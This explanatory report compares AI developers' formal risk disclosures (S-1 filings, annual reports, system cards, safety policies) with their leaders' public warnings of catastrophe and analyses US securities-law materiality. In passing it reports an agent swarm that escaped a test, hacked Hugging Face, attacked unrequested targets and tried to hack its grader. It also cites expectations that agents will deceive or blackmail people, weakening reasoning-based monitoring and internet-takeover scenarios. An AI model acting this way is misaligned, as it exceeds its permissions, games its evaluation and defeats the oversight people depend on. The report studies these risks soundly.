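# Do AI companies' formal risk disclosures match their leaders' public warnings of catastrophe?

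## What counts as a formal risk disclosure, and what would a match look like?

The heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have said publicly that the technology could kill huge numbers of people or take control of the future away from humans. Their companies also describe risks in formal disclosures, which are documents that carry legal or regulatory weight, such as papers for investors, technical reports on their models, safety policies and letters about pending laws. Whether these disclosures match the public warnings depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

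Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a clear example. In September 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience in Washington that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He had been asked for his "p(doom)", which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market. In the filing, it disclosed that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI systems could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

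Both statements are about the end of humanity or something close to it. But Amodei gave his own opinion and a number, 25%, while Anthropic gave no number and wrote about other people's worries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. That is a fair description of Anthropic's sentence, but it doesn't yet show whether the sentence conflicts with Amodei's 25%.

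### Who writes the documents, and who can punish a false one

Form S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it first sells shares to the American public. It contains the prospectus, which has a Risk Factors section on what could make the shares a bad investment. The company writes the form with its lawyers and the banks that will sell the shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the law firms Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields alongside Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. It also carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged the "accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. If a statement proves false, buyers can sue later, and the SEC's enforcement lawyers or federal prosecutors can bring cases.

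Once a company has listed, it files an annual report on Form 10-K for its existing and prospective shareholders. Item 1 describes the business and Item 1A lists the risk factors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* that a false or incomplete 10-K exposes the company to action by the SEC, private plaintiffs and, in serious cases, prosecutors.

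A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on what one model can do, how it behaved in tests, which dangers the testers looked for and what safeguards the developer added. The developer's technical staff write it, usually for release alongside the model, and customers, outside researchers, officials and journalists read it. A frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, covers the whole company and sets out which dangerous abilities in a model will trigger which safeguards. It consists largely of promises, so it turns out false if the company breaks them, but the company can usually rewrite them.

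In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a false system card or policy if it makes deceptive claims to consumers. California went further in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

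The last type is the written position on a bill, in which a company asks lawmakers to pass, amend or drop it. Policy staff write these letters for legislators and their aides. Lying to a committee under oath is a crime, but most of the letters are opinion and forecast, and a company that plays down a danger in one runs little legal risk.

The documents backed by the heaviest penalties, the S-1 and the 10-K, exist to protect investors, so they address danger most narrowly. System cards and safety policies deal directly with harm to the public, but the penalties behind them are much weaker.

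### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and harm to the company

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or comparable harm, but the threshold varies between documents. California's act sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A company could therefore report a "catastrophic risk" under California's definition that falls far below OpenAI's threshold.

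Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. A permanent loss of control would be existential, though it could in principle happen with few deaths. Anthropic's phrase "catastrophic or existential" covers both kinds of risk, so a reader can't tell from it how much of the worry concerns extinction and how much concerns disasters on the scale of a war.

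Risk disclosures also differ in whose harm they cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sets out two standards. Under financial materiality, a company need only disclose the risks that matter to investors, on the theory that harm to outsiders eventually comes back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Under impact materiality, it should also disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. American securities filings follow the financial standard.

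The authors tested how much the difference matters. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told investors before and afterwards. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, meaning AI that made errors, broke down or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The authors could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they can't say whether the missing harms cost the companies nothing or went unreported. Past incidents also can't show how a company would treat a disaster that hasn't happened. Still, the gap is very large, and it persisted when the authors compared different harms within the same companies.

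The financial standard fits extinction awkwardly. In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, written for securities lawyers, Ervine (2026) noted that risk factors describe what makes an investment risky and protect the company against lawsuits, and asked who would be left to sue after an extinction. When she searched existing filings for such warnings, she found statements that AI may have broad effects on society. The companies presented these effects as a risk to their reputation, and so as a reason their shares might fall.

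### Why a mention is too little

Checking whether a filing mentions the danger that the chief executive talks about would be the easiest test of a match, but a weak one, because many filings mention AI risk only in general terms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The average company in 2024 had 2.7 sentences on the subject. When the researchers read the filings of 50 companies closely, they found much of the language vague, hypothetical or so general that almost any company could use it. None of the 50 disclosed anything about dangerous capabilities in AI models.

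Allmendinger and colleagues counted an incident as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned that type of risk, using a list of 24 types. By this test, companies failed to disclose half of the incidents either before or after they happened. The undisclosed share fell to 42% with seven broad categories and to 26% when any mention of any harm from AI counted, so the result depends heavily on how loose the test is. Even the 24-type test is generous, as they say, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. One incident that counted as disclosed was Google's Gemini chatbot telling a student to die.

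Length is also a poor guide. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts the words in the risk factors of several technology companies' first prospectuses. Anthropic had the most, at 69,800, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not associated with catastrophic risk, came second with 50,400.

### Six points of comparison

A better test breaks each statement into parts. Six seem to be enough.

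The *harm* is the event itself: extinction, mass death, a wave of cyberattacks, a bad quarter.

The *cause* is what brings the harm about, and the main distinction is between the company's own models and AI in general. Anthropic's prospectus covers both. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a passage that begins "Even if our own models do not cause such harm" and goes on to describe an accident at any frontier developer. In the sample that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read, large technology companies often blamed misuse by third parties and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems.

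Speech and filings seem to differ most on *likelihood*. The word "could" in a filing is compatible with one chance in four and with one in a million. Spoken figures also vary, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's estimate as a range, 10% to 25%. The researcher in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) named both a harm and a number, but he doesn't run the company, so his estimate can't be taken as its leaders' view.

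*Timing* covers how soon the harm might come and whether some version of it has already happened. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that in as little as six months to a year, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. The filing's sentence on existential risk includes no date.

The *adequacy of safeguards* is whether the speaker thinks present protections would work. A company can be blunt about this in a filing. In a prospectus passage quoted by ABC News, Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them.

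Finally, *who is hurt*: the public, the company's customers, or its shareholders.

A public warning and a formal disclosure can name the same harm and still differ greatly. Suppose the chief executive of an imaginary AI developer says on a podcast: "There's maybe a one in ten chance that something we build gets away from us in the next five years and most people on Earth die. We don't know how to prevent that." Her company's annual report, published the same month, reads: "The use of artificial intelligence by third parties could lead to loss of life on a global scale. We believe our safeguards are appropriate. Any such event could reduce demand for our products and lower our share price."

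| Point | Chief executive | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Most people on Earth die | Loss of life on a global scale |
| Cause | A system her own company builds | Other people's use of AI |
| Likelihood | One in ten | "Could" |
| Timing | Within five years | No date |
| Safeguards | Nobody at the company knows how to prevent it | Appropriate |
| Who is hurt | Most people on Earth | The company and its shareholders |

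Anyone searching the annual report for a mention of mass death would find it and record a match. The other five rows all differ. (It may look odd that the harm agrees and the victims don't. The deaths are in the annual report, but as an event in the background, and the only loss it follows up is the company's.)

The five differences aren't equally serious. The annual report omits likelihood and timing, but this is weak evidence of anything, since a company can leave out a percentage because its lawyers object to including one. It is worse that the report directs the reader to a different cause. The two texts contradict each other on safeguards, so at least one of them is wrong. A sensible comparison therefore separates omissions from contradictions, and gives a contradiction about safeguards or cause far more weight than a missing number.

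### Which companies to compare

Some developers of advanced AI have public securities filings, so one can compare their leaders' remarks directly with documents that investors can sue over. These developers include Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Ortutay compares the two companies' prospectuses. Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta have filed annual reports for years, so one can also check whether their wording changed as the technology did.

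OpenAI is the chief developer outside this group. In *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, Wehner (2026) wrote in June 2026 that the company had submitted an S-1 confidentially, so the SEC's staff can see its risk factors but the public can't. Leaving OpenAI out because it has no public filing would be a large omission. Allmendinger and colleagues, who had to exclude private companies, note that the databases link it to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. For OpenAI, the comparison has to rely on system cards, its safety policy and its positions on bills.

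The remaining companies are exposed mainly as investors. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon holds one in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both and sells them chips. All three file annual reports and depend on developers whose leaders talk about catastrophe. There is some reason to expect them to write less about it, because Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 58% of incidents when they supplied the AI system, but before only 24% when they used someone else's. Investors are even further removed from the system than its users, though the study didn't measure the effect of owning shares in a developer. The grouping is rough in places, since Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, and Alphabet, which builds Gemini, is also a large shareholder in Anthropic.

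## What have AI companies' leaders said in public about catastrophe?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The list of signatories shows that the industry was divided then much as it is now. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, names many of them in the evidence for its index of AI companies. Dario Amodei and three of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's laboratory Google DeepMind, and his co-founder Shane Legg. Two co-founders of xAI signed, but Elon Musk, who leads it, didn't. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed, but its chief executive, Satya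 Nadella, didn't. Nor did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia or Sundar Pichai of Alphabet.

Signing committed the signatories to little. The sentence names the worst possible harm but omits its cause, likelihood and timing, and whether anyone can prevent it.

### Amodei's number and his deadline

Amodei has been more specific than anyone else on the list. In July 2023 he warned US senators that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years, according to the Future of Life Institute, but he gave no probability. His best-known remark, the 25% estimate he gave Axios in September 2025, has no timeframe.

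The figure also isn't tied to a clear event, since "really, really badly" could mean extinction, a worldwide dictatorship or something milder. The term p(doom) is no more specific, because "doom", as Axios explained in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, covers everything from bad actors with powerful weapons to systems beyond human control. The 10% to 25% range often attributed to Amodei comes from a 2023 podcast with Logan Bartlett, where he was a little clearer. He meant something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, and he included misuse by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself. A catastrophe on that scale needn't kill everyone, so headlines that present either figure as the odds of extinction overstate what he said.

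In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million people that suddenly appears, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working ten times faster than everyone else. He worried that the country might have hostile goals of its own, that terrorists might get its help, or that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment. He thought AI of this kind might be one or two years away.

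Amodei took a middle position on the first of these dangers. He thought it too simple to argue that training an AI to achieve many different goals will inevitably teach it to seek power because power helps with nearly every goal. He denied that disaster was inevitable, "or even probable", from first principles. But he worried that models pick up strange behaviors for many reasons, that some of those behaviors will be persistent and destructive, and that a capable enough model could act on them. For instance, a model might decide that it is in a video game and that it wins by exterminating everyone else. He called humanity's odds "good" if it acts carefully, and wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

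By September Amodei was much more urgent. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described how the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he called on the industry to slow down.

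This is the most specific warning any of the chief executives has given. Amodei described what a swarm could do if it were as badly behaved as OpenAI's and more capable, but he didn't predict that one would do it. He measured the damage in dollars and mentioned no deaths, although he expected the scale to grow as AI became more powerful. The sum is hundreds of times California's legal threshold for a catastrophe, but damage on that scale would fall far short of extinction. He also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

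On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objected to the idea of a fixed probability of catastrophe, comparing it to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He argued that the risks depend on what developers and governments choose to do, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". The same day, he announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

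His 25% figure and his phrase "very small" are consistent if the first is a forecast of what people will do and the second describes what they could do. On that reading, most of the 25% is a judgment about human choices. But someone who read only the November essay would think him far more confident of avoiding catastrophe than the audience in Washington did.

### Altman and his colleagues

Altman's position has moved more than any other leader's, and in both directions. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". TweakTown reported that he later said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AI escaping human control was "not my top worry right now", though it had worried him more in the past and might again. In 2025 he wrote that living through the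 arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

The swings in 2026 were faster. In late July, days after the news about Hugging Face, Altman announced on a podcast that the singularity had arrived, meaning that AI could now improve itself, and called this "awesome for the world" (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). On the same podcast he described some other companies' visions of the future as "quite terrifying", which Al Jazeera linked to Anthropic in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people controlling the technology (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...*).

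Ten days later, Altman sounded more worried. In an interview with Axios (2026) at a meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina, he said coming models would be "sobering for everybody" and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He still hedged, saying that he didn't want to go "too doomer" and that things had "all gone quite well so far", and on stage he presented OpenAI as a company of "pragmatic centrists". The hack alone can't explain the change, because it happened before the cheerful podcast, and Altman put more weight on how quickly the models were improving. When Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, Altman agreed within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

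His colleagues were blunter that month. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for "extreme caution" and doubted that any laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed "for much longer". His technical reason was that OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and its tests indicated that this method was becoming less reliable. He also expected some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people to achieve them.

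Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that "a genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible without action, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week that Coxon's warning spread, went further than either of them. He expected that if anyone built superintelligence without more robust alignment, humanity would permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die". Pachocki published on OpenAI's own site under his title, and Christiano is a director, so their statements are stronger evidence of what the company's leadership believes than Ball's essay is.

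On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, lists OpenAI as a third author, so it also represents the company's position. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that they warned people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman seems never to have given a probability or date for a catastrophe in his public remarks.

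### Musk's several probabilities

Musk has given many percentages for the risk from AI, but it is hard to tell which outcomes they refer to. In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In September 2023 he told senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". At a Saudi summit in 2024 he put the chance of AI going "bad" at 10% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute quotes all three statements.

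In July 2026 the editor of The Economist asked Elon Musk whether he still put the chance that killer robots would end humanity at 10% to 20%. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he didn't dispute the figure. She asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding, and he said yes, because he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reported that Musk accepted a 20% chance of annihilation, but that was the top of the range the interviewer had put to him. He was more definite about control. He expected AI to pass human intelligence in about five years and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten. He also thought the most likely result was enormous benefit for everyone.

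In September, Senator Ted Cruz recalled Musk telling him there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, a second-hand account reported by TMZ (2026). That month, Musk told China's state broadcaster that the chance of a good outcome was about 90% and of a bad one 10%, according to the Russian site Life.ru (2026). Asked about the danger at a conference in Los Angeles, also in September, he joked that we are all going to die anyway, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported. In early December, he told Tablet magazine that there is always some chance of humanity coming close to extinction through a natural disaster, a world war or AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

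These remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since 10% lies within 10% to 20% and all the estimates are above zero. But "kill us all", "goes bad" and "a bad outcome" are different events, and only the prediction about who will be in charge has a date. An investor comparing Musk's view with a SpaceX filing would have to choose which of these remarks to use.

### Hassabis and Legg

The two DeepMind founders have been steadier and less specific. Hassabis argued in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and must not delay its response in the same way. In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, which can do good but "could also be terribly destructive". He also called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous" and thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, was a "handful of years away".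 Legg said in 2025 that governments can and should regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute, which collected these remarks, lists no percentage estimate of the risk from either man. The 2023 statement is still the clearest public sign that Legg takes extinction seriously.

### The leaders who play it down

Pichai, Hassabis's boss, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Two years earlier, on 60 Minutes, he had said the downside was humanity losing control of the technology. Many in the Paris audience represented governments that were deciding how much to regulate and spend, which may explain some of the difference. Alphabet's chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory have described the danger very differently within the same year.

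On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024, Zuckerberg said he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI, and he found the concern about bioweapons reasonable. He counted AI that deceives its makers among the "longer-term theoretical risks", and Meta concentrated on the harms it could already see. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the worry that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S."

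Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Huang told The New Yorker the same year that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. By September 2026, Axios reported, Huang was among the industry leaders talking openly about the arrival of AGI. He clearly sees the technology as more powerful than he did in 2023. He based his earlier reassurance on AI being simple data processing, so it is weak evidence of what he would say about the danger now.

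### What employees said, and why it isn't the company's view

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and explained why on X. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that those building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting to fear in private. If he is right, which outsiders can't check, even the leaders' public warnings understate what they think.

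Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". All three posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, which summarized them as a warning about "this decade". That matches Coxon's timeframe, but Hubinger's extends to 2036.

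Hubinger's figure is the only probability here that comes with both a definite event and a deadline. It is also conditional, since he considered the risk from current models low and was concerned about superintelligence that arises when AI systems build their own successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In a television interview a few days later, Coxon said he expected AI's abilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. He named superhuman hacking, new bioweapons and the control of drones and robots as powers it could gain in the future, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*.

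None of these statements is Anthropic's position. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", Marks was speaking in a personal capacity, and Coxon had just left. Anthropic's spokesperson talked of "unprecedented risks" and "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and gave no number. Marks's remark about senior staff was his impression of his colleagues, and he offered no survey to support it. Still, it is a reason to ask whether the board and the lawyers had heard the same opinions when they approved the prospectus a few weeks later.

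### The leaders on the six points

The table takes each leader's most definite remarks, with preference for recent ones. "None" means that he offered nothing specific.

| Leader | Harm | Cause | Likelihood | Timing | Safeguards | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Takeover of the internet; at worst, extermination | Misaligned AI or misuse, at any company including his own | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | 6–12 months for the internet; none for the 25% | Need time to catch up | Humanity |
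| Altman | Loss of human control | Superintelligence far beyond people | None | None | Must improve before AI goes further | Humanity |
| Musk | End of humanity; humans no longer in charge | AI in general | 10–20%, 10%, or above zero | Ten years for loss of control; none for extinction | Wants rivals to check each other's models | Humanity |
| Hassabis | Something "terribly destructive" | Misuse and deceptive AI | None | AGI in a "handful of years" | Need international action | The world |
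| Legg | Extinction | AI in general | None | None | Need regulation | Humanity |
| Zuckerberg | Bioweapons; concentrated power | Untrustworthy governments or companies | None | Deception is "longer-term" | Focus on present harms | The public |
| Pichai | Missing out; in 2023, loss of control | Too little AI; in 2023, AI itself | None | "At some point" | None | Those left behind; in 2023, humanity |
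| Nadella | None | None | "Not at all worried" | AGI not coming fast | None | None |
| Huang | None | None | Never worried | None | None | None |

The leaders who warn of catastrophe say least about how likely it is. Only Amodei and Musk have given numbers, and neither number is tied to a clearly defined event or a date. A filing that omits a probability is therefore consistent with what most of these leaders have said. A contradiction is more likely over safeguards, because Amodei, Altman and Pachocki have all said that present methods won't be enough for what is coming.

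### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's AI Safety Index includes an indicator for how openly companies talk about extreme risks. For each company, institute staff collect interviews, testimony, blog posts and signatures on open letters in a file that they update with each edition. Outside experts read the file along with other evidence and give letter grades for broad domains, so this indicator has no separate grade. The file does include written verdicts, which the late 2025 update partly carried over from that summer's edition.

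The institute rated Anthropic best, finding that its leaders "regularly and pro-actively communicate extreme risks". It found that OpenAI's leaders did so "sometimes" and that Altman appeared to have "tempered his warnings". That assessment was fair in 2025 but is out of date after the autumn of 2026. Meta and Alibaba rarely raised the subject, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had begun to discuss it more.

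The institute's staff picked the quotations by hand, and the institute is a campaigner that has publicly called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company that exaggerated the danger would also do well on this measure. The dating is careless in places. Hassabis's remark about climate change, for example, appears under 2024, although The Guardian printed it in October 2023.

Some AI leaders have said more about extreme risks than their companies have published. Musk had warned about AI for years, but xAI's own communications contained nothing on extreme risks. DeepMind's leaders regularly raised these risks in interviews, but Google's leaders did not, and corporate communications rarely mentioned them.

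## What does securities law require a company to say about its risks?

Under US securities law, what belongs in a company's filings depends on what matters to someone buying its shares. A chief executive's warning on a podcast that AI might kill everyone therefore doesn't by itself oblige the company to include the same warning. The test is surprisingly hard to apply to a 10% chance of human extinction.

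### Item 105

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the descriptive parts of filings, requires the Risk Factors section. A company must discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky" and explain concisely how each one affects the company or the shares. The company must write the discussion in plain English and, in a prospectus, place it directly after the summary, according to the text of the rule in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*.

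Item 105 does not require a company to give a probability or date for a risk, or to describe harm to the public unless that harm would also affect the company or its shares. A filing can therefore comply fully and still omit several of the most striking points in the leaders' warnings.

Until 2020 the rule covered the "most significant" factors. The SEC changed this to "material" factors to steer companies toward risks that reasonable investors would think important when deciding whether to buy. The SEC expected more tailored and perhaps shorter sections, according to the National Law Review at the time. The amended rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that includes them must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the whole section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

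Risk factor sections didn't get shorter after the 2020 change. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, was a commissioner in 2005, when the agency extended risk factors from prospectuses to annual reports. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Many companies kept their long sections and put a summary on top, and at many large companies the sections grew. Anthropic's runs to 90 pages. Atkins called the result disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers", and he had earlier complained that cautious lawyers "dump the kitchen sink in", as Bloomberg Government reported in *SEC Chairman Atkins Eyes More Limited Corporate Risk Reporting* (2025).

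Atkins suggested two remedies in the speech. If risk factors are meant to inform investors, the SEC or each company could publish a separate list of risks common to nearly all businesses, such as natural disasters and new laws, and the filing could refer to it. If they are mainly a defense against lawsuits, the SEC could rule that a company doesn't mislead anyone by leaving out publicized events that are likely to affect most companies.

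As far as the public record shows, neither idea had become a formal proposal to amend Item 105 by early December 2026. The SEC had invited comments on all of Regulation S-K until April 13 (Atkins, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Its agenda then listed a proposal on the "rationalization" of disclosure for October (Fenwick, *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*, 2026). The Regulation S-K proposal it published on November 13 concerns only executive and director pay (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026). So Anthropic and SpaceX wrote their prospectuses under the 2020 rule.

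### What makes a risk material

The word "material" does most of the work in Item 105, and its meaning comes from two Supreme Court cases.

*TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) arose after National Industries bought about a third of TSC and then proposed to buy its assets. A TSC shareholder complained that the papers sent out before the vote omitted facts about how much control National already had. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The justices rejected a looser test that would have counted anything a shareholder *might* find important. They feared that managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia, which Atkins thinks has more or less happened anyway.

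*TSC* concerned existing facts, but a risk may never materialize. The Court addressed uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was talking to a buyer. Shareholders who relied on the denials and sold missed the higher price the buyer later paid. Basic argued that merger talks aren't material until the two sides agree on a price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude, given the size of the company's whole business.

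The Court set no formula or threshold, but its approach is close to calculating an expected loss, so a remote event can be material if it would be large enough.

### A 10% chance of losing everything

Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, and suppose its leaders think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If that happens the shares are worth nothing. The expected loss is

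0.10 × $1.5 trillion = $150 billion,

or about nine times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the danger is spread evenly over the decade it comes to about 1% a year, so shareholders as a group face an expected loss of roughly $16 billion in the first year alone. Even if the leaders are a hundred times too pessimistic and the true chance is one in a thousand, the figure for the decade is $1.5 billion. On a simple reading of *Basic*, the risk is obviously material.

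There are three problems with this calculation.

Investors could sue over an undisclosed risk of catastrophe without the catastrophe happening, because the shares can fall when the risk becomes known. This weakens the best-known objection, that nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company's prospectus omits the risk, and six months later a newspaper prints a board memo that puts the odds at one in four. If the shares drop 20%, the people who bought in the offering can go to court over the omission. The SEC can also act without waiting for anyone to lose money.

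A more serious problem is that the loss doesn't depend on whose model causes it. If one company's system kills everyone, the shares of its more careful rivals become worthless, and so do those of companies outside the industry. That makes extinction look like a generic risk, the kind that Item 105 discourages companies from presenting. The only parts specific to a company are whether its own products add to the danger and whether it has reason to doubt its own safeguards. A reader can't tell from the 10% figure how much of the risk those parts account for.

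Investors normally protect themselves against one company's troubles by owning many companies, and against a bad stock market by owning some bonds, but neither protects them against human extinction. Let *S* be what the shares will be worth if humanity survives, *B* what a government bond will be worth in that case, and *p* the chance of extinction. The expected payoffs are (1 − *p*)*S* and (1 − *p*)*B*, so their ratio is *S*/*B* whatever *p* is. An investor who cares only about money should therefore make the same choice between the two whether the chance of extinction is zero or 10%. She might reasonably respond to a warning of extinction by saving less and taking more vacations, but the warning gives her no reason to prefer one security to another.

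Suppose instead that the 10% consists of a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of an accident in which the company's own model kills thousands of people, and lawsuits and regulators then destroy the company while the rest of the economy carries on. The accident risk is worth about $120 billion, and an investor can avoid it by buying something else. A strictly financial reading therefore gives the odd result that the smaller disaster is more material.

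A court might not follow the arithmetic that far. The test in *TSC* is what a reasonable investor would consider important, and it would be strange to hold that a reasonable person would not care that her investment may help to kill her. Atkins, however, wants the SEC's rules to rest on "financial materiality", and no court seems to have decided the point. Still, the example shows that a figure like Amodei's 25%, which combines extinction with lesser disasters, includes some risks that plainly belong in a filing and others that arguably do not.

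### How a warning protects the company that writes it

Risk factors also help the company in court. In *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors*, Eth and Greer (2024), who are securities litigators, observe that public companies include them in nearly every filing and press release, partly as good practice and partly because Item 105 requires them in some filings. These warnings can help a company defend its optimistic statements. Suppose an AI developer forecasts that its revenue will triple, but a regulator then halts its training runs, revenue falls, and shareholders sue over the forecast. If the company had warned that a regulator might halt its training runs, it has a good defense.

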